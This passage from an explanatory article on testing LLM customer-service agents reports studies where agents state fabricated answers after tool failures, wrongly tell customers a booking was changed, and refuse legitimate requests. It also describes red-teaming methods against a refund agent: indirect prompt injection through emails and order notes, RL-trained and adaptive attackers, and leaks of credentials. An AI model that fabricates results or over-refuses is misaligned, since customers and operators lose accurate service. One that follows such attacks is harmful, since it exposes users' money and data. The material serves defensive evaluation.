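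The comparison favours AgenTest in some ways. It counts violations of AgenTest's own specifications. Reviewers read every AgenTest conversation but only the flagged conversations from the other methods, so violations that those methods' judges missed weren't counted. Still, even if τ²-bench's check had caught only 40% of the violations in its runs, the true number would have been about 12, well below 20.

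The last column of the table is the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that people confirmed. When precision is low, people spend a lot of time checking false alarms. MANTRA's checks reported 281 failures, of which 16 were real. τ²-bench's 25% is not as bad as it looks, because the reviewers counted only broken rules, and an agent can fail to complete a task without breaking one. AgenTest's judge was much less reliable when customers cooperated. Half of its 38 alarms in the cooperative round were false, compared with 15 of 157 in the varied rounds.

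AgenTest also got 66 of its 551 specifications (12%) wrong. Thirty had no basis in the source, 19 contradicted the instructions or tool documentation, and 17 left out a condition. Specifications drawn from the model's general knowledge were the least reliable, at 81% correct. A wrong specification can make a good agent fail the test, so someone who knows the business should review the specifications before anyone relies on the results.

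A more serious weakness is that AgenTest tests one specification at a time. The other methods together found violations of 26 specifications on DeepSeek's model and 49 on Qwen's. AgenTest missed 20 of the 26 and 25 of the 49, even though it had tested them all. Most of the violations it missed arose in long conversations where the user had several goals, such as booking a flight and also asking for compensation. A refund agent might wait for confirmation in a simple conversation but fail to do so when the customer also wants to exchange a toaster and change an address.

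This small overlap suggests that many violations remain undiscovered. On DeepSeek's model, AgenTest found only 6 of the 26 violations that the other methods found. If the 89 violations it found were the same share of all violations, the total would be 89 ÷ (6/26), or about 386. That is probably too high, because the methods explore different kinds of conversation, but the true number could well be much higher than the 109 the methods found in total.

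### Checking the trace and the final record

A check of the final database would have missed about 60% of the runs in which AgenTest found a violation. Most of the missed runs left the database unchanged, and these made up 42% of all failing runs on DeepSeek's model and 37% on Qwen's.

People also disagree with final-state checks in both directions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. People rated 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customer isn't always a better judge, since someone who receives a refund that the rules forbid may be satisfied. But with disagreement on this scale, a team should read some of the passing and failing conversations before trusting the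 score.

The check itself can also contain a bug. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, investigated one in a program that scored τ-bench conversations after they ended. To calculate the expected result, τ-bench resets the database, carries out the correct actions in it, and leaves it in that state. Chen's program read the database afterwards, so it could find the correct answer there whatever the agent had done. τ-bench's own score is unaffected because it records the agent's result before the reset. Replaying the agents' actions on a clean database reduced the success rate across 4,320 conversations from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

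A team can guard against this by testing the oracle on runs with known results. For example, the shop could score a conversation in which the agent did nothing. If the oracle reports a successful refund, the oracle is faulty.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

AgenTest's results depend on a language model playing the customer, and such models tend to make an agent's job easier than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models they tried in that role, reaching up to 77.8%.

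Real customers wrote much less than simulated ones and were less polite. Among people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. People also tended to leave out details. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer gave a full name, email address, order number and date, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

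More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated customers. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The researchers suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

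*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Because the error varies with the task and the speaker, a shop can't correct it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

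Simulated customers also break their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 tasks and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions.

The simulated customers' most common mistake was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. It also means a test can't check whether the agent asks for identification if the customer opens with a name and phone number. Customers abandoned their goal less often than they made this mistake, but when they did, the agent's success rate was about 51 percentage points lower. Some apparent agent failures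 are therefore mistakes by the simulated customer.

In one conversation that passed, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never did. A judge that reads only the messages could miss this, so the trace should include the customer's actions as well as the agent's.

Teams can ask a model to play less cooperative customers. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) uses marketing research and real conversations to describe users who ask for services the agent can't provide, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. In the shop example, one customer might write only "kettle broken", and another might ask the agent to repair it. Neither is hostile, but either could lead the agent to do something that the cracked-kettle test wouldn't reveal.

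### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

AgenTest needs a specification that determines the right behaviour. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether a system's answers to related inputs are consistent. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as

$$R_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n)\Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_n)).$$

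Here $f$ is the system under test. If the inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are related by $R_i$, the outputs must be related by $R_o$. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 3.7 and −3.7. A tester can check this without knowing what 3.7 squared is.

For the refund agent, a useful relation is that *rewording a customer's request must not change whether the agent issues a refund*. The shop could take old conversations, have a model reword the customers' messages, and compare the agent's refund calls. Nobody would need to work out who was entitled to a refund, because if the agent refuses one version and refunds the other, at least one decision is wrong. The test would miss mistakes the agent makes on both versions, such as wrongly refunding a 45-day-old kettle each time.

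The two versions can also disagree by chance. Suppose the agent wrongly pays in 5% of runs whatever the wording. Single runs of the two versions will then disagree 9.5% of the time. Each disagreement reveals a mistake, but it doesn't show that the wording caused it. To find out whether it did, the shop has to run both versions many times and compare the rates.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are all old models now. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying relationships between people or things. In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate for individual relations ranged from zero to 80%.

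Many of these alarms were false. The researchers reviewed nearly 1,000 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Sometimes the altered question no longer made sense, as when a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the program that compared the answers marked two as different when they meant the same thing. The refund agent largely avoids the second problem, because comparing two refund calls is much easier than comparing two paragraphs. The shop would still have to check that the rewording hadn't changed the request.

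The relations also missed many errors. A model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the altered version. About 11% of the tests revealed an inconsistency even though the original answer was correct, so a conventional test of that answer would have passed. Metamorphic tests are therefore most useful alongside tests with known answers.

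When Cho and colleagues reran the failing tests until each had ten results, only 28% failed every time, and about 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. They concluded that randomness wasn't a major concern, but these figures give some reason for caution. Even a consistent failure can be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failing test of ordinary software leads to a place in the code, while the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie somewhere in a model's billions of parameters.

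*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mortar, a method that extends the idea to whole conversations. Mortar makes some changes that should preserve the context of a dialogue and others that should alter it. For example, the refund agent's decision should stay the same if the customer chats about the weather first, but it should change if the customer mentions that the order belongs to a neighbour.

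CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, made this kind of test part of a systematic plan. Researchers had already tested language models on particular abilities, such as handling negation. CheckList organised such tests in a grid, with a row for each ability and a column for each of three kinds of test:

- *Minimum functionality tests* are simple cases with a known answer. If the customer writes "I don't want a refund, I want a new kettle", the agent must not issue a refund.
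- *Invariance tests* make a change that shouldn't matter, such as giving the customer a different name.
- *Directional expectation tests* make a change that should push the result one way or not at all. Making an order older should never make a refund more likely.

In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList's grid of abilities and test types is a simple form of input coverage, since an empty cell means that nobody has tested that ability with that type of test.

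### When the tools fail

Agents also have to handle tool failures. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced nine kinds of failure into 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They tested four agents, based on two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a total of 2,100 runs. Each task had another route to the right answer.

The agents found the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rest were honest failures, in which the agent reported a problem or gave no result. Some kinds of tool failure were much more likely than others to produce false answers:

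| What the tool did | Correct answer | False answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Returned garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Refused permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned at the point of failure. False answers occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that the misleading data caused much of the difference.

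Telling the agents not to make things up reduced the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Adding a second model to monitor the agents and code to check their answers against the tools' output reduced the overall rate to 10.8%. With partial data, 32.1% of runs still produced false answers, because an answer based on half the rows agrees with what the tool returned.

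A larger model doesn't necessarily handle tool failures better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) found that these failures reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and that a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter one. Many of the faults were permanent, so some of the drop was unavoidable. What a customer-service agent tells the customer after a failure matters at least as much as whether it completes the task.

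*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a failure in τ-bench's airline tasks in which the agent tried to change a booking and the tool reported success without making the change. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that it had changed the flight. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw the unchanged booking. In another 27, it saw the booking only after relying on the report, and in 26 of these it no longer maintained the false claim at the end. In the remaining 17, it relied on the report after it had already seen the unchanged booking.

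GPT-5.6-luna rechecked the booking before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, and accepted the false report in only one. DeepSeek-V4-pro never rechecked the booking and accepted the false report in all 30 of its runs. A shop can decide that payments are important enough to check twice, though it isn't entirely fair to blame an agent for believing its tools.

The shop could test this by making its refund tool report success without sending any money. The agent should look up the order again before telling the customer the refund has gone through. The trace might contain a valid request, a confirmation and a successful refund call even though the customer never got the money, so the oracle would also need to check the payment record.

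## Experiments with adversarial inputs

An adversarial test uses input chosen to make the system fail. Someone who wants a shop's chatbot to give them the refund on a stranger's order can reword the request after each refusal, start a new chat and try again the next day. The shop therefore needs to know about the worst conversation such a person could produce, as well as the typical ones. Researchers call the search for such failures red teaming, and it can be done by people, programs or both.

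### What a search can prove

If the red team gets the agent to make even one forbidden refund, the agent has a fault, however odd the conversation was. The shop learns less if the red team gets none, because it knows only that this search, with this much effort, failed. It can't use the rule of three to bound the next attacker's success rate after 300 failed attacks, since those attacks weren't a random sample and the next attacker may be more skilled.

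In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of adversarial testing depend on who does the testing. They ran four automated red-teaming services against ten existing applications, including an online shop, a banking assistant and an email agent. Each of the 46 scenarios had a rule to break and limits on what the attacker could do. Code checked the application's own records to see whether an attack had succeeded, rather than relying on the service's report.

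Three of the services each broke the rule in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and the fourth did so in 29 (21.0%). No service succeeded in more than 15 of the 46 scenarios, but together they succeeded in 18. Nobody knows how many of the other 28 would withstand a better attacker.

In one scenario, an ordinary employee tries to get a memo reserved for management out of an office assistant. Promptfoo, one of the four services, failed in all three of its runs in the main experiment. But in a run the researchers describe as a case study, it got the assistant to reveal all three of the memo's secrets. The settings may have differed, but the success wouldn't be surprising even if they were the same, because three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

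The attacks also took little effort. The services could send at most ten messages in a chat or plant one piece of text for the agent to read. One service, PyRIT, used so few tokens that an average run would cost less than two cents, and a real attacker could spend more. However, the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform.

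### Why an attack success rate isn't a failure rate

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, depends on what a team counts as one attack. In one experiment, PyRIT succeeded in 25% of its runs and at least once in 33% of the scenarios, while the four services together succeeded in 39% of the scenarios.

None of these experiments estimates how often the applications would fail in real use, because the researchers chose scenarios for their security interest rather than from an operational profile. Suppose a shop's AI agent has 100,000 conversations a month, 50 of which are attempts to steal a refund. If 20% of those attacks succeed, only 0.01% of all conversations end in a stolen refund. If someone then posts a successful message on a forum, there could be 5,000 attacks the next month, and most of them might work, even though the agent hasn't changed.

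A low attack success rate can also be misleading when an attacker can easily retry, because only one attempt needs to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. The relevant measure in this case is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attacks succeeds.

Definitions of success also vary. GreyZone counts a partial leak as a success, and in its coding-agent scenario every successful run disclosed only one of four credentials. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated customers to attack a retail agent, and counts a run as a failure if the agent takes a forbidden action or doesn't end up with the correct permitted result. In some tasks, the customer gives up the attack and asks for something legitimate, and an agent that refuses this request also fails. This is reasonable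 to measure, but it means the failure rate overstates how often the agent takes a forbidden action.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

The simplest adversarial suite is a fixed list of attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, so it suits regression testing, but a developer can fix every attack on the list without fixing the weaknesses behind them. Other designs search for new attacks. People can invent them, often in competitions with prizes, or a program can generate many candidates and alter the most promising ones, as STELLAR does. Some evaluations, such as *X-AgentRed* (2026) with its 250 scenarios per agent, assess the breadth and diversity of the search as well as the share of scenarios that end in confirmed harm. An attacker can also adapt to the agent's replies or learn from earlier attempts.

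Training an attacker can make it much more successful. In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained one by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has worked before. The attacker had no tools of its own and could only talk to an agent that did. On very difficult tasks kept out of training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time against an agent running on a Qwen2.5 model, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. On the tasks it solved, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

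A team using the baseline attacker could easily have concluded that the agent was safe. If every attempt had a 1 in 52.3 chance of success, ten attempts on a task would all fail about 82% of the time. The trained attacker also succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. These are old models, so the gap between the two attackers is more informative than their success rates.

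Fixed attacks can also become less effective when the target changes. In *Mind the Gap*, prompts that had worked against a language model alone worked less well against an agent built on it, with success rates of 57% for GPT-OSS-20B and 28% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that used the agent's context and improved over several attempts achieved goals that attacks on the model alone had not. A team that tested only its model, or reused attacks from such a test, would have missed those failures.

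TACT-Bench uses a setup closer to the refund agent. Its simulated customers don't know the shop's policy, have a plausible story, and change their approach when the agent resists. Averaged over six models, they raised the failure rate by 17.53% compared with four existing attack methods. The increase can't all be attributed to adaptation, because the customers' stories and tactics were also designed for these scenarios.

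In a second version, the customer first completed an unrelated legitimate task in the same conversation, which raised the failure rate by a further 17.01%. A test suite that starts every attack in a new chat would miss this effect.

### Which harms, channels and tools the attacks covered

An overall attack success rate depends on the mix of attacks. *SIR* (2026) attacked three models that operate a computer, using 50 cases in seven categories. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 10% or 20% of cases, depending on the model, while attempts to disrupt a service succeeded in 75% or 100%. A suite with more service disruption cases would produce a much higher overall rate for the same model. But some categories, including service disruption, had only two to four cases, so changing one result would move the category's rate by 25 to 50 percentage points.

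The channel of attack also matters. An attacker can write to the agent (a direct attack) or put instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page (an indirect attack). According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, indirect attacks in a large human red-teaming competition succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The models included Claude 3.7, so both rates are dated. Still, if the shop's agent reads product reviews or order notes, a suite that attacks it only through the chat window omits what may be the easier route.

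Results for a model also don't always hold for every agent that uses it. *OpenART Arena* (2026) combined 15 agents with five models and attacked them in eight ways. The choice of agent explained another 7.6% of the variation in attack success after accounting for the model and its capabilities. The environment can matter even more. Microsoft found that frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune to certain attacks in a marketplace of agents. In a larger network, even models such as GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents.

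The shop could keep a grid of the attacks its red team has tried, with the attacker's goals as rows and the channels as columns, and note the languages and tools used in each cell. It would learn more from finding that nobody had tried to get a refund sent to a stranger through an order note in Spanish than from testing another hundred English chat messages about kettles.

### A thousand successful attacks can be one fault

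A red team that reports 1,000 successful attacks may have found anywhere from one fault to 1,000. Automated searches tend to repeat attacks because they reuse what works. Kachman found that the trained attacks usually converged on similar short patterns. In GreyZone, 84 of the services' 134 successful runs came from seven scenarios in which every service succeeded every time.

A large benchmark can have the same repetition. TACT-Bench has 2,024 adversarial tasks, all based on 17 that the researchers wrote by hand. They varied the customer's tone, split requests into smaller steps, replaced names and other details, and put legitimate tasks first. These variations help measure how consistently an agent resists an attack. But an agent that passed all 2,024 tasks would have resisted variations on 17 attacks, so the shop should not treat the result as resistance to 2,024 separate attacks.

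One way to test whether failures share a cause is to fix the suspected cause and rerun the attacks. Suppose the red team has 1,000 conversations in which the agent refunded a stranger's order, and the shop adds an ownership check to the refund tool. If 980 of them no longer produce a refund, they shared a cause that the check removed. The other 20 need a separate explanation. The shop would have to rerun each attack several times, because some would fail by chance, and check that the change hadn't stopped all refunds.

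Failures may have only a few underlying causes. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team found four recurring problems in six months of assessments: missing access controls, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted network connections, and passwords or keys stored as plain text. All four are in the software around the model, so a team can often find and fix them with ordinary engineering.

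### A coverage measure built for safety tests

Neuron coverage can't distinguish a new kind of attack from a new topic of conversation, because both activate neurons that earlier tests did not. In *RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria), Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by measuring only the activity related to harmful requests.

The method starts with about 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set. It records the model's internal activity on each one and uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the 64 directions in which that activity varies most. Some of these correspond to recognisable subjects, such as deception, violence or self-harm. For a test prompt $x$, the score in direction $j$ is

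$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\mathsf T}(h(x)-\mu_0),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activity on the prompt, $\mu_0$ is the average activity on the calibration set, and $v_j$ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions in which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. If a suite does this for 32 of the 64, its coverage is 50%. Two others also treat the directions one at a time, and the remaining three look at combinations.

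Wei and colleagues tested RACC by adding different kinds of prompts to a suite of harmful ones. They used two collections of harmful prompts and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in coverage.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
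| Rewordings of prompts already in the suite | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Prompts that had succeeded as attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most when the new prompts were harmless, which makes those measures useless for this purpose. RACC changed little when harmless prompts were added. When suites of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, RACC rose by 52% and the neuron measures rose by about 1%.

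In another experiment, half of the candidate prompts were harmless or reworded duplicates. After choosing half of the batches in the SorryBench version, RACC had a valid ratio of 70%. The neuron measures had a ratio of 25%, which is worse than the 50% or so expected from random choice.

The evidence that RACC recognises successful attacks is weaker. Wei and colleagues write that successful attacks consistently raised coverage more than other harmful prompts did, whatever the settings, but their results for one model, Vicuna, don't support this. On the three measures that treat directions separately, successful attacks raised coverage more in only 1 of 18 comparisons across settings and collections. The prompt that added most to one of the other measures was a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers.

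RACC also depends on the calibration set. When the researchers calibrated it on two categories of harm, suites about two other categories scored 25% lower than suites about the original two. They present this as evidence that RACC measures specific kinds of harm, which seems right. But it also means a suite exploring a danger nobody thought to include in the calibration set could score low for doing so.

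The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so the shop couldn't use it on a rented model. It also measures prompts that ask for harmful text, but a refund request isn't harmful in itself. Whether it breaks a rule depends on who owns the order.

### Tests that never reach the risky action

An attack test can pass because the agent resisted the attack or because the attack could not have succeeded. Suppose the red team asks for a refund on an invented order number. The lookup tool finds nothing, so the agent can't issue a refund, and the test would pass even if the agent had no rules at all.

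In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 136 tasks forbid certain tools or certain ways of using them. In 926 of 2,176 runs (42.6%), the agent never had access to any of the restricted tools. Withholding a dangerous tool is good design, but a pass in such a run is no evidence that the agent would have followed the restriction if it had the tool.

In another of its tasks, the attack did reach the risky action. The user asks to move someone else's appointment and claims to have permission. Of 16 systems, 13 tried to do it. The booking software checked who owned the appointment and rejected all 19 of their attempts to cancel it. The benchmark still failed these 13 runs because it checks for forbidden calls. A check of only the final appointment would have missed the agents' mistake.

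A test can also stop too early. In one GreyZone run, a false invoice led the banking assistant to select the attacker as the payee. The assistant then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended because the script had no more user messages. GreyZone counted the attack as unsuccessful because no money had moved. That is correct by its definition, but a hurried customer might have confirmed.

*ANGLER* (2026), which attacks agents that use websites, rejects any test case that refers to something that doesn't exist on the site. It also checks that the harm hasn't already happened before the run begins. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes a system that inserts attacks at many points in an agent's work, including documents, tool outputs and intermediate steps. A team can therefore test a late step even if an earlier one would normally block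 the attack, though this doesn't show that a real attacker could get that far.

The oracle needs the same care. garak's *agent breaker*, an automated test for agents that use tools, uses a model to judge from the agent's output whether an attack worked. Such a judge could count an attack as successful when the agent only claimed to have made a refund.

To check that the attack would succeed without the relevant rule, the shop could use real test orders and delete the rule, as suggested earlier for the 30-day limit. The results should separate attacks the agent refused, attacks the software blocked and attacks that never reached the refund step.

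### Do adversarial tests crowd out common faults?

One objection to adversarial testing is that few customers try to deceive an agent with elaborate stories, and testing for those who do takes time away from testing for ordinary mistakes. AgenTest's results showed that awkward customers can easily trigger such mistakes. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, point out that agents can expose sensitive information even when users make harmless requests, while much of the earlier research on leaks concentrated on attacks.

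This is a good argument against testing only with attacks, but a rare attack can still be important. Tsoukalas and colleagues' rule allocates tests by multiplying how common a situation is by how much damage a failure does, and a stolen refund can do far more damage than a clumsy reply. An attacker can also make a rare situation common by repeating it. Some faults that a red team finds will also affect honest people. For example, an agent that can't stop a thief from using a stranger's order may also let a customer cancel her husband's order by mistake.

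The objection is stronger when it comes to fixing the agent, because an agent that refuses everything passes every attack test. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore pair each attack with at least one similar request that the policy allows. In one scenario, the attacker wants a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval, while the honest customer wants the refund put on a gift card already on the account. Their combined score scales the credit for refusing an attack by the agent's success on the matching honest tasks. An agent that refuses every attack but completes half of the honest tasks gets half the credit, and an agent that refuses every request gets none.

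The two defences tested reduced the failure rate under attack by only 8% to 9% on average and didn't consistently improve the combined score. A team that looked only at the attack results would have counted both as improvements.

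## Studies of the test suites developers use

Few developers of open-source agents seem to test them against attacks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 projects and found tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks in only eight (5.1%). Prompt injection includes the indirect attacks described earlier, and a jailbreak is a message that gets a model to ignore its rules.

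The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent", and added projects from curated lists. A project qualified if it had at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), used a language model, included a runnable program, and let the model take actions such as running commands or editing files. Reviewers then read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, what safeguards limited it, what tests existed and how its actions might cause harm. They had to support every label with evidence from the project's files.

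| Kind of test | Projects | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% | OpenHands, a coding agent, tests whether it cleans up old workspaces |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | Browser Use, which controls a web browser, tests whether it blocks prohibited sites |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% | Google's Gemini CLI tests whether the agent chooses the expected tools |
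| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% | Hermes Agent tests its scheduled tools against prompt injection |

A project can appear in more than one row. The third row includes ordinary benchmarks, so it doesn't mean that half the projects test their agents against hostile users.

Safeguards were much more common than tests of whether they withstand an attack. In 45 projects, the reviewers found a way for untrusted content, such as a web page, to influence a sensitive action, and 39 of those projects had some form of approval or authorisation. But Dai and colleagues report that 97.8% of the projects that needed prompt-injection or adversarial tests had none, which would be 44 of the 45.

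In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent had several routes to much the same action, and a safeguard on one might not apply to another. For example, if the shop's refund agent also answers email, a test of the ownership check in the chat window doesn't cover refunds requested by email. Dai and colleagues recommend giving each powerful route a test that fails if someone removes its safeguard.

### What a repository can and cannot reveal

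A project's public files can show that a test exists, but not whether it works. The percentages count projects, so a project with a single weak security test counts the same as one with hundreds of good tests. Developers may also run tests they don't publish, especially attack tests.

The labeling also has weaknesses. The reviewers used automated searches and language-model summaries to help find relevant files, then checked them by hand. They didn't measure how often two reviewers would independently assign the same label, because they were still developing the categories. Small differences between the percentages are therefore unreliable, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 87.3% and 5.1%. Even if the reviewers missed as many projects with attack tests as they found, the share would be only about 10%.

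The sample is less informative about customer service. Of the 157 projects, 72 were coding assistants or tools for automating software engineering, and customer service wasn't a category. A company whose agent can pay out money may test it more carefully than a volunteer tests a free coding tool, or it may test it with only one scripted conversation.

### Which parts developers test

An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), counted individual tests instead of projects, using test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to the predictable parts, such as tools and the code that coordinates steps. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

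Developers mostly adapted familiar testing methods. For example, a test can allow for varied wording by checking that a reply contains "$40" instead of comparing the whole reply with a fixed sentence. They used methods designed for unpredictable output, such as evaluation with the tool DeepEval, in about 1% of tests.

Hasan and colleagues call the neglect of prompts a critical blind spot. That seems right for projects with no other tests, because a change to the prompt or the model could alter the agent's behaviour without any test failing. But counting test functions may understate how much developers test prompts, since one function can run 500 conversations. Developers may also keep such evaluations separate from the unit tests the researchers studied.

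The predictable parts aren't well tested either. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the test suites of ten popular agents. They focused on the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its memory and enforces permissions, and traced which harness code depends on the model's output. In the shop's agent, that code would include the part that takes an order number from the model's reply and passes it to the refund tool.

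The table gives the results for this code in four of the agents, with the average for all ten.

| Agent | Lines run | Branches run | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

On average, the suites missed about two-thirds of the mutants, the small faults that the researchers introduced. A score of 100% may be impossible because some mutants behave like the original code, but that doesn't explain a score as low as 3.6%. Line coverage also has limits as a measure, since Kimi Code's tests ran nearly 93% of the lines but missed 29% of the mutants.

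Kimi Code's developers made it easy to write varied tests by building reusable tools for producing fake model replies, sequences of tool calls and server responses. OpenClaw's tests also used fake replies, but its developers had organised them less systematically, so testing a new situation could mean rebuilding the whole set-up.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decisions in this code, such as whether a reply contains a tool call. The tests exercised every outcome of only 26% of these decisions, and half were never reached. Decisions that enforce a policy had the highest rate of full coverage, at 15 of 30. Only 9 of 51 decisions about recovering from errors were fully covered, which is worrying because agents often stated false answers as fact in the experiments with failing tools.

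To find out whether better tests would reveal real bugs, the researchers built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the uncovered code. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, of which 88 were new. Developers had confirmed 69 of these by the time the paper was submitted.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which already had tests for removing sensitive values from the results of its actions. When a password or key was in a list inside another list, the program failed to remove it from the saved history. Dai and colleagues count a project like this as having security tests, even though those tests can miss a leak.

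HarnessTester found only 43 (17%) of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, even though the researchers told it which functions or classes to test. The best existing tools found two. Another seven of HarnessTester's tests seemed to find the bug but were wrong. One of them left out a required part of a tool call and checked that the program handled the omission, although nobody had promised that it would.

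### No agreed standard

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted adequacy standard for agents, so developers have no agreed rule for when to stop testing. According to a study they cite, developers use their own judgement, for example by testing unusual cases, reading a sample of traces or setting an acceptable failure rate. This makes it hard to compare one project's testing with another's.

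Their article is an overview that argues a position, and its account of current practice relies heavily on that one study. But none of the experiments described so far, including those on prompt coverage and AgentAssay's five measures, contradicts it. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of tool use, traces, memory and changes to the outside world, but they don't say how much coverage of each is enough.

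### Passing tests with bad code

Tests of AI-written code have had more scrutiny than most, because researchers use them to rank models. Jiawei Liu and colleagues gave an early warning about these tests in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which describes EvalPlus. They took HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and generated about 80 times as many tests for it. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the larger set of tests, and two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it.

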